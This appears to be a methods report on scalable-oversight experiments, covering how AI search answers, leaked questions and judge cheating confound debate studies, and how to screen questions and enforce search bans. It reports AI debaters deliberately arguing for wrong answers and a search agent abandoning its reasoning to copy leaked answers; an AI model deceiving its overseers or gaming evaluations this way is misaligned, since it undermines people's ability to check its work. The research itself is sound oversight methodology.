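A search ban can't exclude the know-or-defer strategy, because judges can follow it without a browser. The strategy works as long as judges know things that the model doesn't, and they gain less from it as the model improves. In the calculation above, people gain 18 points over a model that is right 57.2% of the time. They would gain about 2 points over a model that is right 95% of the time, and nothing over one that knows everything they know. An experimenter who bans search therefore still needs to account for prior knowledge and deference,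 for example by recording a first answer and splitting the results by whether the model was right.

### AI answers on search pages

Experimenters who allow search usually want to keep judges from using other AI systems. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research each question on the open web but told them not to use "generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat, etc." The list includes chatbots, which people have to open on purpose, but not AI answers on search pages, probably because the rule was written before Google made them a standard feature in 2024.

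Google calls these answers AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes them as a single prose answer placed above every other result, and notes that many users may not realise a machine wrote it. A judge who searches Google can therefore break the rule against generative AI without knowing it. Even a judge who recognises the overview can hardly avoid reading it at the top of the page.

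How often a search returns an AI summary depends a great deal on the query. Pew Research Center found one on 18% of the Google searches it studied from March 2025. The share rose from 8% for searches of one or two words to 53% for searches of ten or more. Judges' searches tend to be at the upper end of this range, because pasting the experimenter's question into the search box is the obvious thing to do.

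The rates have since risen. In December 2025, Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). AI Overviews appeared on 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries, 86.2% of a set of factual questions, such as when someone made the first mobile phone call, and 94.6% of complex questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Rewriting the factual questions as keywords lowered their share only to 76.5%, so telling judges to search with keywords won't solve the problem.

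By July 2026, AI Overviews appeared for an estimated 43% or 48% of all Google queries, according to two companies that track search traffic (*Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing*, Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 97.0% of 499 English queries on Google. The queries probably explain the difference, since many everyday searches are for a particular website or shop. The higher figure is the better guide for the questions in an oversight experiment.

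Overviews are also right often enough to replace a judge's own work. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. Oumi searched Google using questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, and assessed 1,609 of the resulting overviews. About 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. About a third of all the individual claims lacked such support.

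Oumi used AI models to mark the answers and checked a small sample by hand. It sells tools for building models of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. The Decoder reports that Google sees "serious holes" in the study. According to Webb, a Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not represent what people search for. Webb replies that Google's Gemini models score within about 3% of the same accuracy on a version of the test that Google has checked. The objection about real searches matters less here, because short factual questions with one correct answer are more like an experimenter's questions than everyday searches are.

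The toy model gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a judge pastes every question into Google and accepts whatever the overview tells her. If overviews appear on 86% of the questions and are right 91% of the time, she finds the correct answer on about 78% of all questions and accepts a wrong one on about 8%. That leaves 14% to judge for herself. A protocol that raises her accuracy on those from 60% to 70% lifts her total from 86.7% to 88.1%. An improvement of 10 points in *v* has shrunk to 1.4 points, and almost no study with human judges is large enough to detect that. (The two rates come from different sets of questions, and overviews would surely do worse on specially written legal or surgical cases, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not a forecast.)

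Giving overviews to the search-only group as well doesn't fix this, because questions the overviews settle can't show a benefit in either group. It may also create a new problem if the experimenter is testing a Gemini model. Grossman and colleagues note that a lightweight Gemini model writes the overviews, so the search-only judges would be getting help from a closely related model.

AI overviews also weaken claim checking. A judge who searches for a claim about an enzyme and reads the overview is checking one AI's statement against another's. The pages cited in the overview often don't support everything in it, and she may never open them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people who saw an overview were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session. Overviews appear on particular kinds of searches, so they may not be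 the whole cause. If a judge reads only the overview, a record of the pages she visited would be empty even though she had read a complete answer.

Overviews also make it harder to know afterwards what a judge saw. Grossman and colleagues found that the sources in overviews vary more between two runs of the same query than ordinary results do, and are more sensitive to small changes in wording. On average, 18% of the sources that appeared in either the overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. An experimenter who finds no answer in the ordinary results therefore can't rule out that the overview gave one.

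### Rules that can work

The first change should be to word the rule as a ban on any answer or summary written by an AI, including those on search pages, instead of a list of products. A list will soon be out of date, and it may lead judges to think that anything missing from it is allowed. The rule should also cover conversational search such as Google's AI Mode, which Search Engine Roundtable reports is growing even faster than AI Overviews.

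Telling judges not to use AI-generated answers is not enough when the search page shows one at the top. Grossman and colleagues mention that adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab of the results removes it. Both methods work for only one search at a time, so a judge who has to do this herself will sometimes forget and will have read the answer before she notices.

The experimenter can hide AI overviews for the judge by building a search page that sends her query to a search engine and shows only the ordinary links. This is technically feasible, since Grossman and colleagues used a commercial service to collect the ordinary results and the overviews for each query. The same page can record every search. It needs testing shortly before the study begins and again while the study runs, because search companies change their pages without notice. Judges can still follow a link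 to a page that an AI wrote, and no setting will prevent that.

Experimenters could also change the search engine, but they have to test the exact combination of engine and language. In the audit of Baidu and Google, Baidu gave overviews for 82.0% of Chinese queries but only 4.0% of English ones.

An experimenter who can't control the search page at all may do better with a frozen collection of web pages than with a ban she can't enforce. She saves the pages that judges are likely to need, removes those that state the answer, and lets judges search only within the collection. This is less realistic than searching the open web, but every judge has the same evidence, and she can publish it.

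An experimenter can instead explicitly allow AI overviews. This makes sense for a company whose raters see them every day and that wants to know whether debate adds anything to the search engine they have. She should then allow overviews in every group that may search, save a copy of each one that judges see, and describe the comparison as one between the protocol with AI search and AI search alone. It would also help to run each question through the search engine several times beforehand and record how often the overview is right. This accuracy rate is a second deference benchmark, since judges who score below it would have done better by copying the overview.

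## Choosing questions that a search does not settle

A rule about sources matters only if the sources contain the answer. The experimenter therefore has less to enforce when the questions are harder to settle by searching, like the Python questions rather than the warfarin question.

Researchers have several ways to write questions that a search does not settle. Each tests a different skill in the judge and fails in a different way.

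| Design | What blocks lookup | What it leaves to test | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | The judge doesn't have the text that holds the answer | Weighing quotations from a text she can't read | The text is online |
| Reworded exam question | The new wording doesn't match the published one | Applying an expert rule to a case | She searches for the concept instead |
| Constructed language | Nobody has published the translation | Applying grammar and vocabulary | A dictionary settles it |
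| Program output | No page lists the output for that input | Tracing code | She runs the code |
| New or private material | Nobody has published the material | Whatever its writer builds in | The facts behind it are public, or it leaks |
| Generated problem | A program makes up fresh facts | Following a chain of reasoning | She solves it without help |
| Future event | There is no answer yet | Weighing uncertain evidence | She copies a published forecast |

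### Hidden passages

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Bowman and colleagues had used. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the debaters could read them in full. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

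The judge could question the debaters, and she decided when to stop. Her score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. The logarithm rewards her for stating her real confidence. The penalty for continuing kept debates from running until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and on average they revealed only 3.5% of it.

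Michael and colleagues chose questions that people could not answer by glancing at the story. Most people who had 45 seconds with the text had answered them wrong, and everyone with unlimited time had answered them correctly. The design left judges with almost no prior knowledge, since they began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The 19 participants all worked for New York University, and 12 belonged to its debate team. They served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged two questions about the same story.

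In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the story hidden from judges but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and a second copy of it picked the most persuasive. The 21 judges worked remotely for $35 an hour and gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. On a separate batch of 24 questions, judges saw no transcript.

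| Judge accuracy | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| No transcript | not tested | not tested | 60% |

With human debaters, the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy was just significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, debate and consultancy did not differ detectably, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the AI results are now mainly of historical interest, though the design is still in use.

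### Whether judges could find the stories

The stories in both experiments are in the public domain and available on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. One question was why a character called Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans in "The Cool War". A judge might find the story by searching for the name alone, and pasting one of the debaters' word-for-word quotations into a search engine makes it even easier. She can then search the story for every mention of the Cubans.

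Khan and colleagues write that judges were "not allowed access" to the text, and that the stories are old enough that judges were unlikely to have read them. Michael and colleagues did not show judges the text. In describing its methods, neither team mentions telling judges not to look for the story or checking whether they had. Michael and colleagues note that the stories were online, but discuss this as a problem for future AI judges, which may have been trained on them.

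The results suggest that few judges looked up the story. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and a judge who had found the story would seldom believe a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Some judges may still have looked it up. If judges without the story were fooled half the time, one judge in five could have read it and the overall rate would still be 40%.

Even so, lookup probably didn't create debate's advantage. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so judges in consultancy had at least as good a chance of finding the story as judges in debate. If some judges in both groups found it, the true advantage was probably larger than 10 points.

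Even brief access to the text can matter a lot. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which judges could read the story for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. They suspect that the judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters. Those debates were also shorter, and the judges couldn't ask questions, so skimming may not be the only reason. A judge who finds the story online can skim it for as long as she likes.

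An experimenter who wants to keep this design should commission unpublished stories. If she can't, she could change the names of people and places and reword the sentences debaters are likely to quote, so that searching for them finds nothing.

### Missing information and missing understanding

Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to put her at a disadvantage, but it may also be why debate helps her. Kenton and colleagues tested this with AI judges on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with no help.

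On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), but Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering the question without a debate. Khan and colleagues had already found that debates between GPT-4 debaters did not raise the score of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU exam questions.

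Khan and colleagues explain that a judge who has the relevant knowledge can disregard the debate, while a judge without the article has to rely on it. Such a judge benefits from the debate partly by learning what the article says. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, every judge did better with the article than with debate.

Khan and colleagues also tried removing parts of the debate. Their AI judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. So the checked quotations seem to have helped the judge more than the arguments did. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a much more capable system would have a tool that certifies its evidence this way.

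Khan and colleagues read the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, while the judge had made an invalid logical step in 2%. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and found that 11 failed because of the judge's own faulty logic, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The comparison is rough because the first judges were people and the second were AI models, but the results are also what we would expect if the first task tests whether the judge receives the right information and the second tests whether the judge can follow it.

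Someone who supervises a very capable system may have every relevant document and still not understand why its answer is wrong. The main drawback of hiding a text from judges is that it does not reproduce this situation. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both list this among the limits of their results.

Later evidence from people is more encouraging than the evidence from AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues described earlier, human judges improved after reading a debate even though the experimenters had hidden no text, while weaker AI models did not improve. But those people knew little about the topics, and the debaters supplied facts as well as arguments. Their improvement may therefore also have come from receiving information they lacked, though this gap was less artificial than one created by hiding text.

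### Reworded questions and constructed languages

To test understanding when judges have a browser, an experimenter needs questions where judges can look up the background but not the answer. Recchia and colleagues tried two ways of writing such questions for their second study.

The questions on contract law, evidence law and surgery came from professional materials and were changed so that pasting the wording into a search engine would not bring up the answer. Experts helped with the changes and checked the answers. Legal questions suit this approach well because a web page can explain when a letter accepting an offer takes effect, but the judge still has to work out what follows when one party posted a letter on Monday and the other withdrew the offer on Tuesday. The rewording seems to have worked to some extent, since participants who saw the model's answer and then researched each question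 online were still no more accurate than the model.

Rewording is much less effective at preventing lookup when a question asks for a single fact. If the warfarin question became a story about a retired teacher with a urinary infection, a search for the two drugs would still give the answer. Search tools that match meaning instead of exact words can also match a reworded question to the original. And small changes to a legal or medical case can change the correct answer, so an expert has to solve each new version from the beginning.

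The other questions were about Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic. An expert wrote them from scratch, so no web page could contain them. In Recchia and colleagues' printed example, the judge has to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options are identical except that one has *klaku* and the other *krixa*. For participants, GPT-4 translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream".

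A judge can settle the question by looking up both words in an online dictionary. She is technically checking claims, but those claims together decide the verdict. A dictionary would help less if the options used the same words in different structures, because she would then have to find the relevant rule and apply it. The grammar judgments in Recchia and colleagues' first study are closer to this case.

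### Programs, new material and generated problems

When the question is what a program outputs, as in the NYU pilots, the obvious way for a judge to defeat the design is to paste the function into a free website that runs code. An experimenter who allows search therefore has to let judges read documentation but forbid them to run the program or use AI tools, which can easily trace short functions. Michael and colleagues expect future debates about programs to require tools that run code. That makes sense when the question is whether a large program has a security flaw, but not when it is what a small program prints.

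Experimenters can use new or private material to test almost anything. For example, a company could ask judges what caused each failure in its unpublished incident reports. The danger is writing new questions about old facts, as Carro and colleagues did with the Joint European Torus.

New material also hasn't been checked the way a public dataset has. Three or five careful readers had validated each QuALITY question that Michael and colleagues used, but debaters who knew the stories still rated about 10% of the "correct" answers as no better than the alternative, and another 3% as worse. An experimenter who writes her own questions and has one colleague check them should probably expect a higher rate of such problems.

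Generated problems have answers that are correct by construction. PrOntoQA, one of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, consists of invented facts such as "Fae is a cat", some general rules, and a statement to prove or disprove, such as that Fae is not herbivorous. Kenton and colleagues made a wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct chain of reasoning. Judges cannot look up what Fae eats because Fae is invented, and the generator can supply new problems as needed.

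A patient judge, however, can solve such a problem with pencil and paper. To keep her at a disadvantage, the experimenter has to make the chains very long or the time very short, and the experiment may then measure her concentration more than her ability to supervise. The puzzles also leave out most of what makes real arguments hard to judge, such as vague terms and evidence of uneven quality.

### Events that have not happened

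In January, nobody can look up whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by March. Judges have to weigh incomplete evidence, as supervisors often do, and they can use the whole web to do it.

Judges can also find other people's forecasts. If a judge copies the odds from a prediction market, researchers will credit the protocol for the market's accuracy unless they include a search-only group that could copy the same odds. The debaters don't know the outcome either, so they may know little more than the judge.

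Chance also adds a lot of noise. If every event in a study has one outcome that is 70% likely, a judge who always picks the more likely outcome will be right only 70% of the time. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts gets more information from each answer, but the experimenter still needs many questions and has to wait for the events. She also has to stop collecting answers before the first result comes out, or the last judges to respond will be able to look it up.

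### The Google-proof criterion

All these designs try to predict which questions will resist search, but researchers can also test this directly. The term "Google-proof" is associated with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A question meets the criterion if skilled people from outside the field still fail to answer it correctly when they have access to the web. Khan and colleagues describe the questions as written by experts in each subject, with answers that are hard to find on the internet.

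This standard is stricter than requiring that no single page contain the answer. A determined person can often piece an answer together from several pages, and a question solved that way would fail the test. In effect, the criterion makes a search-only group part of creating the questions.

Choosing a question that a search does not settle doesn't guarantee a useful experiment. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, they found that GPT-4 debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case, so the debates gave the judge little help. They call this finding anecdotal, and current models would presumably do better. In one of their tasks, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer and hid it from the judge. This informs the debaters, but it turns the question back into a hidden-passage task.

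The criterion also applies only to the format the non-experts saw. Kenton and colleagues reduced the GPQA questions to two options each. Someone who couldn't identify the right answer among several options may well find a reason to reject the single wrong option that remains.

### How resistance wears off

The label "Google-proof" describes how certain people did on a question with the search tools of the time. Researchers publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the work, and exam-preparation sites and forums then copy them. Search tools also get better at finding what is online.

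In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents that search the web on six sets of medical and scientific questions and checked whether the pages they opened contained the answers. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, where several of them work. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages that revealed the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The share was 8% for medical questions from MMLU and between 1% and 3% for the other four sets.

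The agent was right on 97.5% of the MedMCQA questions for which it found the answer but not the exact wording of the question. Wang and colleagues describe a case where it dropped its own reasoning as soon as it found the answer on a homework-help site.

They estimate that leaks of this kind raised scores by up to 4%. That is much less than the share of leaked answers on MedMCQA, presumably because the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway. It scored 72.5% on MedMCQA without search and 87.3% with it. Most of this rise seems to have come from ordinary research, but that can also confound an oversight experiment, because a judge who can work out the verdict from a few good web pages doesn't need the debate.

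How many answers leak also depends on the searcher. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, Tongyi DeepResearch opened a page that gave away the answer for about 3% of questions. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues sampled. An experimenter who had screened MedQA only with Tongyi DeepResearch would have thought that very few of its answers leak.

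Wang and colleagues find that older sets leak more, because people have had longer to copy and discuss them. Age isn't the whole explanation, since Tongyi DeepResearch found answers about as often on MedQA, from 2021, as on a set from 2025. Wang and colleagues recommend private or freshly generated test questions. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes how benchmark builders similarly keep collecting new questions or transform old ones in a controlled way. Both methods postpone the problem, since new questions start to age once published.

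### A screening procedure

An experimenter can check how searchable her questions are before paying judges. She starts by searching for the exact wording of each question, with and without quotation marks, and for each answer option. This takes a minute or two per question and finds any that are already published. She should read any AI overview as well as the ordinary results.

Next, she searches for paraphrases. She can describe the problem in her own words, search for its key terms, and try the names and quotations that a judge would pick up from the debate. She should also give each question to a good search agent and read the pages it opens. The agent's verdict is less informative than those pages, because the agent may have already known the answer.

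She then runs a search-only pilot with people like her future judges. They should have the same search page and time per question as those judges, a bonus for correct answers, and no help from the AI under test. For each question, they give a verdict and save any page that settled it.

One searcher per question isn't enough. Suppose 40 out of 100 questions have answers on the web, and a typical person finds such an answer 70% of the time. A single searcher would miss 12 of the 40, and after the experimenter had dropped the other 28, a sixth of her remaining 72 questions would still be searchable. With three searchers per question, only about one would slip through. (This assumes that each searcher has the same chance on every question. In practice some answers are hard for everyone to find, so rather more will get through.)

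The experimenter has to set the cutoff before she sees the results, or she will be tempted to keep the questions she likes. A reasonable rule is to drop any question for which at least one of three searchers found a page that settles it. Keeping only the questions that all three got wrong can badly skew the set when each question has two answer options, even though the rule looks stricter. Suppose that on 90 questions the web is no help and people guess, and that on 10 a popular page misleads everyone. All three searchers will be wrong on about 11 of the 90 and on all 10 of the others. The web would then mislead people on nearly half the questions she keeps, and that alone would make judges with a browser do worse than judges without one.

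A study designer should also limit how much search can help across the whole question set, for example by requiring that a search-only group score no more than 10 points above people who can't search. New people have to do this check, because some questions will have survived the first screening only because the first searchers were unlucky. A small pilot that finds no difference is weak evidence that the questions meet the limit, because detecting a 10-point gap takes several hundred judgments per group.

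Finally, she repeats the screening shortly before each new study, even if the questions haven't changed, and records the date and the search tools she used. She needs spare questions to replace any that fail. If she wants to use the set again, she can publish a few examples and share the rest on request, at least until she has finished with them.

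## Keeping judges to the rules and recording what they look up

Screening never removes every searchable question, so an experimenter who restricts search also has to check whether her judges followed the restriction. Often a paper's only evidence is that the researchers told them to, which is weak, especially for remote judges. A remote judge works alone on her own computer, usually with a phone in reach, and the experimenter sees little more than her verdict. Looking up answers earns her more money if there is a bonus for correct ones, and it saves her effort even if she is paid a flat fee per question.

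The tutorial in the first study by Recchia and colleagues tested participants' understanding of points such as how long to spend on a question, but not of the ban on outside sources. They mention one violation, which they found while reading the 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model wrong. They don't describe a similar reading of the other 696. Anyone who looked up an answer without mentioning it would have seemed to have caught the model's error on their own.

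### What survey researchers have found

No oversight experiment seems to have measured how often judges break a search ban. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in online political quizzes, where people can look up the answers.

In *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, Clifford and Jerit (2016) asked people in ten samples whether they had got help from the internet or another person during a short quiz. Between 24% and 41% of students admitted it, compared with 14% of campus staff, 14% of an online panel, and 4% to 7% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

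Clifford and Jerit then tested ways to prevent lookup on 845 students. With no instruction about lookup, 41% admitted looking something up. A sympathetically worded request not to do so reduced this to 22%, a 30-second limit per question to 16%, and a pledge to answer without help to 9.5%. Average scores also fell, from 5.1 out of 8 to between 4.3 and 4.5, so people really were looking things up less. In the online panel, however, the pledge cut admissions from 14% to 6% without detectably changing scores. Lookup may have had little effect on scores there, or people who had pledged may have been less willing to admit breaking their promise.

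Trap questions detect lookup without relying on people to admit it. They are so obscure that almost anyone who answers one correctly must have looked it up. In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell asked people what year the US Supreme Court decided *Geer v. Connecticut*. Some had first read an instruction not to look anything up, which warned that correct answers to some questions would reveal that they had. Others read the instruction and were also asked to promise to follow it. The table shows how many answered trap questions correctly.

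| | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first trap question | 18.1% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| First study, second trap question | 23.5% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Second study | 16.7% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The instruction cut lookup by about two-thirds, and adding the promise had no consistent further effect. The rate on the second trap question was lowest, at 3%, when the instruction and promise were combined with a request to stop, which people saw only if they answered the first trap question correctly.

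DeBell also found that people are less likely to admit looking up an answer if they were told not to. In a survey of 3,000 people, 75% of those who looked up the trap answer admitted it when they had received no instruction against lookup, compared with 56% when they had. A researcher relying on admissions alone would conclude that the instruction cut lookup by 70%, when the real reduction was about 60%.

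Time limits do little to prevent lookup in oversight experiments, because judges need minutes to read a debate and looking up an answer can take less time than that. In Clifford and Jerit's study, the median student who admitted looking up answers took 27 seconds per question.

The most direct evidence comes from browsing records. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) combined these with survey answers from a German and an American panel. Depending on the question, up to 12% of people looked up the answer, and 23% did so at least once over several surveys. In the American panel, which used a pledge, the figure was below 1%. The panels also differed in other ways, so the pledge may not explain the whole difference. YouGov reports a survey in which browser histories showed only 2 of 505 people looking up answers. But the researchers downloaded the histories from the machines after each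 interview, which suggests that people were not alone at home.

### Paid participants who use AI

Judges can now also ask a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from online workers. Of those researchers, 44% had noticed AI use in their data.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the US about drones and privacy during July and August 2025, recording typing, copying, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They flagged anyone who had copied survey text and pasted in outside text, had pasted at least once per open-ended question, or had admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 84% of 49 people on MTurk. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to check how many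 of the flags were right.

They also tested two countermeasures. They asked another 50 Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, and flagged none of them. The drop from 8% could be chance, and zero cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting for 51 people, but estimate that at least 27.5% still used AI. In addition, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and 14% may have disabled the page's tracking code.

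Tab switching was a poor signal of AI use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main method for 80% of people, but the main method flagged only 46 of 199, so a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%. Fast completion was no better a signal, although many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues look for it. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes and the others took 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

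These methods would probably miss more in an oversight experiment, because they mostly detect people pasting text into a box. A judge who reads a chatbot's answer on her phone and clicks one of two options leaves nothing for them to detect. Asking her to write down her reasons at least gives the experimenter something to examine.

AI agents that operate a browser may make detection harder still. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them in their 2025 data, so in February 2026 they ran three agents on the survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude agent refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30. A written ban can therefore stop some agents even if their users ignore it. When Claude did complete a survey, its typing triggered none of the usual keyboard events, so researchers who record those events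 can treat their absence as a warning sign.

### How similar these people are to judges

Judges often earn extra for correct answers, which survey respondents usually don't, and judges' questions are harder. People in the first study by Recchia and colleagues spent about seven minutes on each question, so half a minute of searching could save a lot of work. But some experimenters choose judges who have more to lose. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers who had already done a trial version of the task, and paid them at least $840 each for several weeks' work.

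Rates also vary between platforms and over time. MTurk had the lowest rate of admitted lookup in 2014 and 2015 but a very high rate of suspected AI use in 2025. The two measures differ, and the early figures may have been too low, since DeBell cites a 2017 study in which trap questions caught 25% of MTurk workers. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a rate from an old study still holds, even on the same platform.

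For a one-off remote study that clearly bans lookup, it seems sensible to plan for 5% to 10% of judges breaking the ban. Suppose judges get 60% right without looking anything up, and 10% of them look up every answer and get them all right. The group's accuracy rises by 4 points. This mostly cancels out if judges cheat equally with and without the protocol, but looks like a 4-point gain if they cheat only with it. A false gain of 10 points would require a quarter of the protocol group to look up everything, so a little cheating is unlikely to explain a large effect.

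### Ways to enforce a rule

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Money | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and comprehension checks | Misunderstandings | Deliberate violations | Almost nothing | No loss |
| Pay that doesn't reward lookup | Nobody, but it removes a motive | Lookup from pride, curiosity or laziness | Perhaps less careful work | No loss |
| Supervised sessions | Phones and open windows | Quick glances | Staff time | Someone watches the judge |
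| Controlled browser | Other tabs and programs | Phones | Software and technical support | Software on the judge's computer |
| Query log | Searches on the experimenter's page | Searches anywhere else | Some programming | Small loss |
| Screen recording | Anything on the recorded screen | Other devices | Many hours of review | Large loss |
| Questions afterwards | Violations that judges admit | Violations that they deny | Almost nothing | Small loss |

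**Instructions** should come first because they take little effort and work fairly well. The experimenter should state the rule on its own page, specify that it covers AI-written answers on search pages, and require judges to answer a comprehension question about it correctly. She can also ask judges to promise to follow the rule and add one or two trap questions. Trap questions have to be open-ended, since people would guess correctly half the time if there were only two options. Judges also have to answer them without the AI under test, which might give the correct answer without a search.

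Pay should not reward what the rules forbid. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the later participants earned $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. That is reasonable when people may search, but under a ban it would reward cheating. The first study had a cleverer scheme, in which looking up an answer would not help. Participants could earn £6 if an AI model that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 points more accurate on other questions. But nobody earned the bonus, and telling people about it had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

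Supervised sessions are the best defence against judges looking things up on their phones. DeBell describes an earlier experiment by Clifford and Jerit in which 11% of people who took a survey online admitted browsing the web during it, compared with 1% of those who took it in person. A study that needs 700 ten-minute judgments involves about 117 hours of judging, which one supervisor watching ten judges at once could cover in about 12 hours. However, only people who can attend will take part.

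**A controlled browser**, like those universities use for online exams, blocks other tabs and programs. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment platforms should offer one to researchers. It works best with a supervisor who can see whether a judge is using a phone, which the browser can't block.

Query logs are useful whenever judges may search. If all searches go through the experimenter's page, she can save each query, the results it returned and the links the judge opened. She can also record when a judge leaves the page. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* describes code that records this for each question, whereas trap questions and general admissions of lookup can't show which answers it affected. But leaving the page doesn't prove that a judge looked something up, since they may have left to read an email. *How to Detect and Influence Looking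 Up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions* (Gummer, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tries a measure that combines behavioural data of this kind with self-reports.

Marquis proposes flagging answers that are correct but unusually slow. This suits quizzes better than oversight experiments, where a judge who evaluates an argument carefully will also be slow and correct.

**Screen recording** gives the fullest record, but someone has to watch it. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people recorded their screens while researching 48 questions for about 20 minutes each. That comes to roughly 1,700 hours of video, about a year's work for one reviewer. Checking a random twentieth would take 85 hours. Recordings can also capture private messages and bookmarks, so judges need to know beforehand who will watch the recordings. Xu and Malkin regard recording as a last resort.

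**Questions asked after the task** should make it easy to admit a violation. Clifford and Jerit began theirs by saying that many people struggle to remember facts, and Xu and Malkin promised that the answer would not affect pay. Even so, none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, not even the five they had flagged, so admissions give only a minimum count of violations.

### Turning screen recordings into event logs

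Software that turned recordings into reliable logs would remove most of the work of reviewing them. Recchia and colleagues tried to build such software, but errors accumulated in their first attempt.

The software first looked for large changes between video frames, which might mean that the participant had scrolled or switched tabs. It then read the text on the screen and joined overlapping pieces from the same page. GPT-4 described what the participant had done between frames, and another component read the web address. Recchia and colleagues tested the whole system against three 20-minute videos that they had annotated by hand.

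The software caught 55% to 88% of the changes, but only 21% to 32% of the changes it reported were real. GPT-4's descriptions were right 17% to 46% of the time. The software read 61% and 77% of web addresses correctly in two videos and 14% in the third, where joining the text also failed completely.

In the finished logs, 19% to 37% of the logged events had really happened (precision), and 24% to 30% of the real events were logged (recall). With values near the middle of these ranges, a recording with 100 real events would produce a log of about 96 entries, 27 right and 69 wrong, that missed the other 73 real events.

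Such a log is almost useless for an audit. Suppose 10 of 100 recordings each contain one visit to a banned site, and the software detects these visits as often as other events. It will find about three of them. Even if it raises no false alarms, about 7 of the other 97 recordings will contain a visit, so a clean log only lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 7%. Since most entries are wrong, a reviewer also has to check any suspicious one against the video before acting on it.

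The second version was simpler. It shrank each frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and skipped frames whose pattern matched that of the previous frame. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, then transcribed the address and text from the remaining frames. The software logged only two kinds of event, "navigating" and "reading". Recchia and colleagues judged the results "qualitatively much improved", but they could no longer use their annotated videos to measure precision or recall, because the new logs recorded different things.

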